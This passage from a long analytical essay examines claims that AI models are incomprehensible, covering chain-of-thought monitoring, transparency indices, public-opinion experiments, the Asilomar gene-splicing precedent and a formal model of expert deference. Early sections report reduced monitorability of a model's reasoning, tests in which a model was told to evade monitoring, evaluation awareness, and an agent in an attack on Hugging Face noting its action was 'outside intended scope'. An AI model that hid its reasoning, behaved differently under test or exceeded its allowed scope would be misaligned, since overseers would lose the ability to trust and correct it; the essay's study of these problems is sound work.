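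Outside researchers cannot use this method on Claude or ChatGPT without the company's cooperation, because it requires access to the model's internal activity. Some of what is unknown about the leading models is therefore unknown partly because their developers withhold that access.

OpenAI has relied more on reading its models' chain of thought. Pachocki explains that the company tries not to reward or punish this text during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Partly for the same reason, OpenAI designed its first reasoning product to hide the text from users, though its own staff could read it. The company also wanted to stop competitors from training their models on the text.

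Even OpenAI can now rely less on this text, as Pachocki warned. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report of "a substantial decrease" in how well it can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, compared with earlier models. OpenAI adds that its concern rests largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI inserted a caution that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

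Even when an AI's reasoning is readable, there can be too much of it for people to review. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators found a passage in which one agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that its peers were doing the same. According to VandeHei and Allen, the investigators had so much evidence that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered often unreliable.

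Amodei and Pachocki are right that nobody fully understands a frontier model, but the stronger claim that such models are wholly incomprehensible has been false since at least 2025.

### Understanding a system by its purpose and results

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that people who call software incomprehensible are looking for the wrong kind of understanding. Kroll points out that somebody builds or buys a system for a purpose and decides that it is good enough for that purpose, so they must have had reasons. An overseer can ask what those reasons were, who set the goals, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets its requirements. An overseer can also compare the system's inputs with its outputs and with what happens to people afterwards. If the people in charge had no good reasons, Kroll would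 call that malpractice rather than treat it as a sign that the system can't be understood.

On this view, opacity comes mostly from power, because the people who run a system have answers that the people subject to it lack. Kroll is also wary of a right to an explanation of each decision. A computer can attach a plausible explanation to a wrong answer, which may make people trust it too much. Individual explanations also do not reveal whether a system treats whole groups unfairly.

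The argument works well for a tool with a single purpose, such as COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica compared people's scores with their later arrests and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. ProPublica didn't need an explanation of any individual score to discover this.

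Kroll attributes the gap to a difference in arrest rates combined with a requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. Suppose, for example, that police later rearrest 60 percent of people with a high score and 20 percent of people with a low score, whichever group they belong to. In a group of 1,000 where police rearrest 500, the tool must give 750 people a high score. Of the 500 who are not rearrested, 300 have a high score, or 60 percent. In another group of 1,000 where police rearrest 400, the tool must give 500 people a high score. Of the 600 who are not rearrested, 200 have a high score, or 33 percent. Unless arrest rates change or the tool predicts perfectly, the designers cannot equalise these error rates and also have each score mean the same risk in both groups. A legislature can debate which kind of fairness it prefers without seeing the formula.

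*Transparency as design publicity*, a paper that builds on Kroll, recommends explaining a system's design so that the public can judge whether its use is justified. It does not claim that this would serve every purpose people want explanations for.

Kroll's argument is weaker for a general-purpose model. The same model may draft contracts, write software and advise someone with chest pain, and customers find uses that its developer never considered, so there is no single purpose to judge it against. Kroll also says that people consider the behaviour of any artefact while they design it, which is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's description of training runs as experiments with surprising results.

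Outcomes are also harder to check. Next year's bail hearings will probably resemble last year's, but no sample of conversations covers everything people may ask a chatbot or everything an agent may do with new tools. OpenAI's system card also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, as a caveat when a test finds no problem.

Kroll could reply that a company should not release a system it cannot show to be adequate. That is a reasonable view of the company's duty, but the knowledge would still be missing, and a regulator would still not know how much evidence is enough. Applied strictly, this rule might prevent anyone from offering a general-purpose model for open-ended use.

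A model is easier to evaluate when it has a narrow job. A hospital that uses a language model to sort letters by urgency can define a mistake, try the model on letters that doctors have already sorted, and compare its errors with those of the staff. If the hospital does none of this, it cannot blame the complexity of the network. The claim that a model is opaque therefore carries some weight in a debate about releasing a frontier model, but much less when a bank or hospital makes it about a model it uses for a specific task.

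### What companies choose not to publish

Each year since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have measured how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator specifies what a company must publish to earn a point. Of the 100, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, and the rest cover the model itself and what happens after its release. The researchers asked each company for a report. For six companies, including Anthropic, they collected the public information themselves, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

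The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, the latest edition as of July 2026. The fall exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed, because in 2025 the researchers replaced many of the indicators and made others harder to satisfy. They also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32, without which the average would have been about 49.

There is better evidence that companies began to disclose less. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent. Some companies also stopped publishing certain facts. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

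In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. All the companies in the index train neural networks, so the difficulty of understanding neural networks cannot explain the 81-point gap. Stanford HAI, one of the institutes behind the index, concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others earned no points for basic information about their models, such as architecture and size, although a company has to know a model's size to train it.

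Some information may be missing because nobody has looked for it. No company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used. If the training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. A developer has both sets of text and can compare them, but an outsider cannot tell whether it has withheld the result or never checked. Buyers also face a shortage of good public test results for the products in a field. *There is no free benchmark*, a paper about AI for lawyers, calls this shortage illegibility and distinguishes it from uninterpretable models and secretive developers. People can run more tests and publish the results without any advance in interpretability.

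The index counts what a company publishes, so a firm can earn points by candidly describing a bad practice, and IBM's score of 95 does not make its networks easier to explain. Companies also have understandable motives for secrecy. Rivals could copy a training method, and a list of data sources could help copyright owners sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. These motives may explain a company's silence, and a few might justify it, but they are unrelated to whether anyone understands the model.

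A company can also publish a great deal and leave out what matters. In August 2026 Anthropic published 186 pages about its risks, in which Mowshowitz found much that was new and some that was alarming. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he praised the company for disclosing things it did not have to, on the assumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot check that assumption because, as Amodei has admitted, Anthropic chooses what its reports include. Ball takes this as conceding that a report's length does not show how complete it is. Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine the training process as well as finished models.

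### Which questions need new research

Many questions a regulator, court or customer might ask can be answered without progress in interpretability. A company could answer questions about what it did and what it already knows by disclosing that information. Testing can measure how a system performs on a defined task. It can also prove that a model can do something dangerous, but a model's failure in a test does not prove that it cannot.

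| Question | What could answer it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| What data did the developer use, and did it have permission? | Disclosure | Records may be incomplete |
| How large is the model, and how much computing power did training take? | Disclosure | Companies may regard this as a trade secret |
| What was the model meant to do, and who decided? | Disclosure | A general-purpose model has no single purpose |
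| Which tests did the developer run, and which results did it leave out? | Disclosure | Somebody with inside access has to check |
| Did the test questions appear in the training data? | Disclosure | The developer may first have to make the comparison |
| How often does the model make mistakes in a particular job? | Testing | Results may not apply to a different job |
| Does a scoring tool make more errors about one group than another? | Testing | Testers need records of what happened to people later |
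| Can the model carry out a cyberattack? | Testing | Failure in a test does not prove inability |
| Does the written reasoning match what the model computed? | New research; testing can expose some mismatches | Current methods explain only some answers |
| Why did the model give this particular answer? | New research, in most cases | Attribution graphs gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of prompts in 2025 |
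| Does the model have a hidden aim? | New research | Current methods may miss it, and the model may recognise a test |
| How will the model behave in situations unlike any test? | New research | Nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization |

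## What experiments show about people who find AI mysterious

Claims that nobody understands AI could make the public wary of the companies that build it, or impress people into trusting those companies more. Researchers have tested parts of this question, and two of the best-known sets of results seem to conflict. In one, people who know little about AI find it magical and are keener to use it. In the other, people avoid medical AI because they cannot see how it works.

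### Magic and black boxes

In one of seven studies reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 1,006 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population, took a 25-question test on AI. They then rated whether they would rather have a person or an AI do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or a funny story, from 1 (definitely the person) to 7 (definitely the AI). Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.10 points lower, so someone who got 18 questions right would typically give a rating half a point lower than someone who got 13. Differences in knowledge accounted for about a tenth of the variation in people's preferences.

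People with low test scores were also more likely to agree that AI "seems like wizardry" and with similar statements. This sense of magic statistically explained about 10 to 30 percent of the link between knowledge and preference. Three other studies, of 234 students, 401 online workers and 1,099 online workers, showed the same pattern. Each additional correct answer was associated with a drop of 0.05 to 0.09 points on five- or seven-point scales.

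In a further study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and feared its effect on humanity more, yet were slightly more interested in using it. The link between knowledge and interest was very weak, at 0.04 points per correct answer. It also depends on the task. In the last study, 1,006 consumers considered either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion column, or related tasks that do not, such as checking a column's facts. Those who knew less were more willing to use AI for the first kind, by 0.12 points per question, and less willing to use it for the second, by 0.08 points.

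Two of the seven studies, the one of 1,000 people and a comparison of 27 countries, touch on trust in companies. Both used four statements from an Ipsos poll on attitudes to AI, one of which was that the respondent trusts companies that use AI as much as other companies. For the comparison, Tully and colleagues set the poll's results in each country against an index of its AI talent. On average, agreement with the four statements was about 6 percentage points lower for each doubling of the talent score, or about 4 points lower after adjusting for income, schooling and life expectancy. But the index counts things like job titles and programming activity, so it is a poor measure of what an ordinary person in each country knows. None of the seven studies taught anyone about AI to see whether their attitude changed, so something else about people who score well on tests of AI knowledge may explain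 the results.

The second result comes from *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021), which reports five experiments with 2,699 people and a trial using online advertisements. A poster by Cadario (2020) gives figures from an earlier version of the work. People first rated how well they understood the way a doctor, or an algorithm, checks a skin scan for cancer. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.08 for the doctor and 3.99 for the algorithm. After people had to write out the steps, the average fell by 0.56 points for the doctor but only 0.16 for the algorithm.

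This false sense of understanding made the algorithm look worse by comparison. In one experiment, people were 0.57 points less willing to use a service that relied on an algorithm than one that relied on a doctor. The gap was 0.01 points among people who had seen a simple diagram of how each reaches a diagnosis. In another experiment, the gap was 1.08 points without a diagram and 0.58 with one. The researchers also placed Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. People clicked 3.29 percent of the time on an advertisement that said only that the algorithm checks for cancerous moles, and 6.36 percent of the time on one that added that it compares the moles' shape, size and colour.

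The diagrams and advertisements made people feel that they understood the algorithm, and that was enough to make them more willing to use it, even though they learned nothing about how often it was right. A company could use the same technique to sell a bad product, which supports Kroll's worry about plausible explanations.

Both results can hold because Tully and colleagues measured what people know about AI, while Cadario and colleagues changed how well people felt they understood one particular system. Someone can fail a test on AI and still feel comfortable with a skin scanner after seeing a diagram. The tasks also differ. A good joke from a machine is a pleasant surprise and a bad one does no harm, but a patient who may have cancer has good reason to want to know how the machine decides. Comparing a mole with a library of images also doesn't obviously require human qualities, and Tully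 and colleagues found that people who knew less were more reluctant to use AI for tasks of that kind.

So finding AI mysterious can attract people to it or put them off, and the effects are mostly small. Neither result shows that people judge AI well. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes an MIT study in which people without medical training tended to trust an AI's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to notice the mistakes. The reluctance that Cadario and colleagues found in 2021 may not extend to chatbots that give advice in fluent prose.

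### Minds, tools and aliens

Many critics think human-like descriptions of AI mislead the public. The images people have of AI are associated with their attitudes to it. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year. The metaphors, together with the perceptions they implied, accounted for 21 percent of the variation in trust and 18 percent of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. But people who already distrust AI may choose hostile metaphors, so this does not show that a metaphor changes anyone's mind.

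In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording on 815 Americans. Most of them read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in a version that used human-like language or one that avoided it. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, and how much safety testing can achieve. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

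A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and some of their views changed. Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change in views with how well they fit no change. It was 147,324 to 1 for a more negative view of AI's effect on society, and about 37 to 1 for lower confidence in safety testing. The second figure may be less reliable because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. The evidence was about 3 to 1 in favour of *no* change in how responsible readers held developers.

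The substance of a text therefore seems to matter more than its style, at least over a single session. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an older survey experiment, similarly found that people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as Pandora's box, but that adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

Both of Hou and colleagues' texts on language models said that nobody fully understands these models, so the experiment cannot show what effect that statement has. It also did not test the words "grown" or "alien". The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists "alien" and "black box" among the metaphors used in policy debates, but no published experiment appears to compare the effect of calling AI alien with that of calling it a tool.

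### Who gets the blame

People who come to see an AI as an independent being may blame it for harm and excuse its maker. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments by a researcher named Joo in which some participants read about an AI with a name, an age, a height and hobbies. Participants who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it considerably more. They also blamed the company less, but only when they had to divide the blame between the parties rather than rate each one separately.

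This difference may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Petersen found that people held the company less responsible when a text described the AI as the one acting. Hou and colleagues found no such effect on developers. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers responsible even when they saw the AI as a main cause of the harm. Ratings that make people divide responsibility matter as well as separate ratings, because many American juries have to divide fault into percentages.

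In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's files. Jurors first divided fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave it 65 percent and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

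The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors in one case had each first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror moved all the AI's fault to the company | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Second juror shared it out in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
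| Third juror moved fault away from the company | 25 | 30 | 45 |

If the company should answer for everything its AI does, some of the company's fault went to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 such judgments. If sharing in proportion is fair, this happened in 26 of 95. Under either standard, some victims would have lost compensation because a juror had first blamed a machine. The results show that blame placed on an AI does not automatically return to the company. Nguyen and colleagues did not tell jurors that the system was impossible to explain, so the results do not show that such a claim leads jurors to blame the AI.

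### Extinction and present harms

Critics including Bender and Hanna argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group saw none.

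Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had seen. In the second experiment, which came close to supporting the critics, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

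This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of danger at once. But newspaper front pages and legislative timetables have limited room, so discussion of one danger may displace discussion of the other even if people still care about both.

Messages about AI can also change support for regulation. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that good news about AI's environmental impact reduced support for regulating AI. Evidence on warnings comes mostly from people with an interest in the result. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*), who work for campaign and policy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that threats to jobs and mental health stir the public more than the threat of extinction does.

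Engagious, a consultancy, tried out scripts in focus groups for *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). Participants treated future dangers as conjecture when the script referred to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei. After the consultants replaced those references with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, later groups found the danger much more believable. Focus groups are weak evidence, but this hints that the public may give less weight to executives' word than to a real incident.

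### From attitudes to authority

These studies mostly measure attitudes or hypothetical choices. The exceptions, such as the clicks on the skin cancer advertisements and the 401 online workers' reports of how often they had used AI tools, still concern consumer behavior. A person's trust rating can rise from 4 to 5 without any company gaining power. Authority shifts when a committee chooses its witnesses, a regulator accepts a firm's assessment or a government decides whose research to fund. The people who make those decisions deal with lawyers, budgets and lobbyists, and most have never taken part in an online survey. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

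No published study appears to have tested directly whether claims that AI cannot be understood lead institutions to give developers more authority. To test this, researchers could give legislative aides and regulatory staff the same file on a new model, including a safety assessment in which the developer made a mistake that an outside tester could find. One group would also read that nobody fully understands such models. Another would read that researchers can explain some of a model's answers and that outsiders can test it for several dangers. A third would read neither statement. Both statements are true, so the researchers would not have to mislead participants about the science. They could also vary whether the statement came from the developer or an independent scientist.

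Participants would then choose witnesses for a hearing, divide a budget between the developer's own testing and outside testers, and decide whether to accept the assessment or demand the records behind it. With the two possible sources, this makes five groups. Each would need about 400 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so the study would need about 2,000 officials. That is probably more than work on AI in any one national government, so the researchers might have to include local officials or settle for detecting only large effects.

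Researchers could also follow the same offices for a year and track whom officials invited to testify and what records they demanded. If officials who had read that nobody understands the models called more developers and demanded fewer records than the third group, the claim would have shifted authority towards the companies. If they demanded more records, the claim would have reduced their trust in the companies.

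## How scientists came to judge their own field: gene splicing and AI

In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists announced that they could not fully predict the results of some gene-splicing experiments and asked colleagues around the world to stop doing them. By the end of the decade, scientists and the agency that funded them still mostly decided which of these experiments were safe, and the US Congress had passed no law on the matter.

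### From a student's experiment to Asilomar

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA technology, joins DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. She mentioned the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the altered bacteria might carry a cancer-causing gene into people. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz, who already had doubts about the social effects of genetic engineering, gave up the project. Berg at first saw no real danger, but after consulting colleagues he held off too.

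Two years later Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, presented a far easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a history written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, scientists who had heard Boyer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy set up a committee chaired by Berg. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary moratorium on several kinds of experiment. The main worries were genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins and tumour viruses. *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, quotes the committee's warning about new infectious DNA "whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance".

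That warning comes close to an opacity claim, but it covered only particular organisms that nobody had yet made, and further experiments could show whether they were dangerous. The scientists also asked for a moratorium that stopped their own work, so they lost time and perhaps discoveries. According to Grace, every laboratory complied.

In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast to decide whether to resume gene-splicing experiments. Some lawyers, journalists and government officials also attended. The scientists agreed to end the moratorium and rely on containment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: researchers should plan containment as part of an experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The meeting's statement set out four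 levels of physical containment and also recommended biological barriers, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few eminent participants, including James Watson, voted against the final document.

### Who defined the hazard

The organisers explicitly excluded the genetic engineering of people and the use of the technique in weapons. *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in Issues in Science and Technology by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study the place of science in society, adds several more omissions. The scientists barely touched on ecology and did not consider patents, industrial-scale production, or the effects on farmers. They also did not discuss the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess its risks reliably. Most of the speakers were American, a few were European, and nobody came from the developing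 world.

Jasanoff and colleagues think these omissions affected who had authority. Once the question was whether bacteria might escape from a laboratory, the people who worked with the bacteria seemed the natural judges. Anyone who raised a different question, such as who would own the new organisms, could seem not to understand the science. By defining the hazard, the scientists also defined who was competent to judge it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

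Even on technical questions, the scientists' expertise had gaps. Knowing how to splice a gene does not tell anyone how a bacterium spreads through a population, which epidemiologists and microbiologists study. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy, recalls in his chapter *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that many molecular biologists had received only rudimentary instruction in handling dangerous microbes. Researchers at some advanced laboratories still drew up cultures by mouth, with a plug of cotton in the pipette.

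Radical critics of the time used the scientists' ignorance against them. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* called it a "pretense" that molecular biologists, or anyone else, knew enough to guess at the wider ecological or evolutionary dangers. The biologists saw this ignorance as a reason for careful research under their own rules, but the critics concluded from it that the biologists were not experts on the question.

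The charge that the agenda was too narrow is largely right, though leaving out weapons was easier to defend than leaving out patents and agriculture. Governments had already negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Even so, Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, argues that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons, would have improved the discussion if he had attended. Patents and agriculture had no comparable forum. Jasanoff and colleagues regard the later battles over genetically modified crops as the public reopening questions that Asilomar had closed. That is plausible, but those battles came decades later and had other causes too, and a wider agenda in 1975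 might not have prevented them.

### The guidelines and the bills that failed

The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. Since it paid for much of the country's biomedical research, universities had a strong reason to comply. Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines, but generally said they followed them.

The public argument grew after the meeting. Fredrickson describes about five years of hearings, town meetings, lawsuits and draft laws. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a board of citizens to review research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Members of Congress proposed bills to regulate the research in companies as well as universities, but none passed. Jasanoff and colleagues write that many biomedical scientists saw successful self-regulation as a way to avoid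 premature legislation, and that the NIH's advisory committee added a few members to represent the public while Congress was threatening to act.

The scientists' defenders point to the results. In 2008 Berg wrote that Asilomar had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health", and nobody has traced an epidemic to a spliced gene. Researchers learned after 1975, for instance, that DNA often moves between species in nature, which made the new combinations seem less alien. The NIH loosened its guidelines as such findings came in, and Grace reports that by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA work. The meeting also improved ordinary laboratory safety, which would have been worth doing even if gene splicing were harmless.

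This is a good defence of the safety rules, although the lack of an epidemic cannot show whether containment worked or the danger was always small. Politics may also explain why the rules were relaxed. *Molecular Politics*, Wright's comparison of American and British policy, describes corporations, scientists and other groups competing for control of the technology. Pressure for deregulation and fear of foreign competition helped to relax the controls after 1978. The scientific evidence and the commercial pressure both favoured relaxing the controls, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this does not prove regulatory capture, because the public may have lost little when the rules were relaxed.

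However, this defence does not answer the objection about the agenda. Experiments on whether weakened bacteria can survive in the gut have no bearing on who should profit from insulin, or on whether parents should be able to edit an embryo's genes. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) thinks that this kind of self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but eventually produces "reactive distrust". That description fits the long quarrel over genetically modified crops better than it fits medicine, because patients took up genetically engineered drugs with much less protest.

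### Why expertise that cannot be handed over keeps its power

Legislators who suspect experts of bias can still have good reason to leave decisions to them. In *A Theory of Policy Expertise* (2008), the political scientist Steven Callander worked out one such reason mathematically. He started from a weakness in earlier models, which treated expertise as a single piece of information.

In the older models, a policy *p* produces the outcome *p* + ω. The expert knows the number ω and the legislator does not. Suppose the expert wants an outcome of 10 and recommends a policy of 7. A legislator who knows what the expert wants can work out that ω is 3 and, if they prefer an outcome of 12, choose a policy of 9. The single recommendation reveals everything the expert knew. An agency that expects this has little reason to spend years acquiring expertise. The legislature could promise to respect the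 agency's advice, but it would be tempted to break the promise as soon as it heard the advice.

Callander replaced the single number with a random path. As policy increases, the outcome rises by *m* per unit on average, but varies around that trend with variance *s*² per unit. The expert knows the whole path, while the legislator starts with only *m* and *s*². The recommendation reveals one point on the path, because the legislator can infer that the recommended policy produces the outcome the expert wants. The legislator is still uncertain what even a slightly different policy would do, and this uncertainty grows with the distance from the recommendation.

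Now let the legislator's goal lie a distance *b* from the expert's. If the legislator moves the policy *d* units towards that goal, and dislikes misses in proportion to their square, the expected loss is

(*b* − *md*)² + *s*²*d*

The first term is the part of the gap that remains on average, and the second is the uncertainty that comes with moving. A very small move reduces the first term by about 2*mb* per unit and adds *s*² per unit to the second. The legislator therefore leaves the recommendation alone whenever *s*² is at least 2*mb*, or in other words whenever *b* is at most *s*²/(2*m*). If *b* is larger than that, the best move is

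*d* = *b*/*m* − *s*²/(2*m*²)

With *b* = 2 and *m* = 1, the expected losses are as follows.

| Units moved from the recommendation | Loss when *s*² = 1 | Loss when *s*² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |

When *s*² is 1, the legislator does best by moving 1.5 units, most of the way to the goal. When *s*² is 4, every move makes things worse, so the legislator defers to the expert despite knowing that the expert has different aims, and the expert gets exactly the outcome they wanted. Callander concluded that legislatures can delegate only issues that are complex enough, because they could not resist interfering on simple ones.

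A patient may know that a surgeon likes to operate, but cannot learn from the surgeon's recommendation how a lower dose of a drug or a smaller operation would turn out. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) trace experts' power to the ability to give precise advice about one option while keeping their knowledge of the others private. They also show that the 2008 result holds only when the two sides' aims are fairly close, and that it depends on the decision-maker's dislike of risk. In their newer model, an expert can keep control despite a larger disagreement by choosing a recommendation that makes the alternatives look worse.

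People seem to defer less than the theory predicts. In *Mimicking and Modifying*, Glick and Myers (2012) derived the same threshold and tested it on 67 people. In each of 100 rounds, participants saw a computer player's number and its result before choosing their own number. Copying the computer gave the same result for certain, while any other choice added a random amount that tended to be larger the further it was from the computer's number. Participants earned more the closer their result came to zero. They copied only about 62 percent of the time in the last 20 rounds of the condition where they should always have copied. They did quite well in the more predictable conditions but changed the computer's choice too much when outcomes were hardest to predict.

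The participants were volunteers working with numbers, and no biased expert was trying to persuade them. Still, the result suggests that complexity alone may not make a legislature defer. Legislators may have to hear repeatedly that a subject is complex before they defer, which gives experts a motive to say so. In the model, the legislator acts on a belief about *s*², so an expert who persuades a committee that any change to a rule would have highly unpredictable effects gains the same deference whether or not that is true.

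### When the expert does not know either

Callander's expert knows the whole path, and anyone who says nobody understands AI is denying that such an expert exists. A small extension of the model shows how this changes the result. Suppose the expert's recommendation may miss, with variance *v*. The expected loss from accepting it then rises from *b*² to *b*² + *v*. This gives the legislator a new reason to reject the recommendation in favour of the status quo, whose effects everyone already knows, but no new reason to adjust it if the same error affects nearby policies.

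Suppose again that *b* = 2, and that keeping the status quo gives the legislator a loss of 6. Delegating to an expert who knows the path gives a loss of 4, so the legislator delegates. If *v* is 3, the loss from delegating rises to 7, and the legislator would do better to keep the status quo until somebody learns more. Ignorance that everyone shares is therefore a reason to wait, not to hand the decision to the expert. The biologists drew much the same conclusion in 1974, when they stopped experiments whose outcomes they could not predict.

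People can disagree about what the status quo is for AI. Before a company releases a model, the familiar option is to keep it in the laboratory. Once a hundred thousand businesses rely on the model, withdrawing it may be the step with unknown effects. A developer that releases early can thus use caution as an argument for keeping its model available.

In practice a developer falls somewhere between Callander's expert and someone who knows nothing. Its private test results give it scattered points on the path, but it doesn't know what happens between them. The more of these results it keeps private, the more reason an overseer has to defer to it. Publishing them would reduce that part of its power, but the skill and experience that also give it power would be much harder to hand over.

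### How AI safety became a field

Molecular biologists were already an established profession when they began to worry about gene splicing. In AI, many of the people who now advise on the most serious risks belong to a community that formed around worry about the technology before it existed. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University traces the central idea, that machines will rapidly surpass human intelligence and then either destroy or serve people, to the science fiction and essays of Vernor Vinge in the 1990s. Many of the people who later built and funded language models adopted this idea long before those models existed.

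The fullest study of the AI safety community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). It describes how several overlapping groups came together from the early 2000s onward. Some belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Others were longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, or studied threats to humanity's survival. Ahmed and colleagues call the result an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

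Ahmed and colleagues examine four activities that hold the AI safety community together. Web forums and career advice draw in students and steer them towards particular jobs. Forecasts assign dates and probabilities to future AI developments. Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems, and prize competitions pay newcomers to work on them. To illustrate the path, Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary undergraduate who joins a reading group, decides that reducing AI risk is the best use of a career, and goes to work for a company that builds language models, while reading safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Large donations sped up these activities, especially in 2022, when a fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave out grants for less than a year before the exchange collapsed.

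Much of this would be true of any discipline. Economists also recruit undergraduates, teach them a common vocabulary and award prizes. The study shows how the AI safety community holds together and spreads its ideas, but not whether those ideas are right. It does give a reason to check how independently members formed their judgments, because ten experts who agree after separate inquiries provide more evidence than ten who learned the subject from the same forum.

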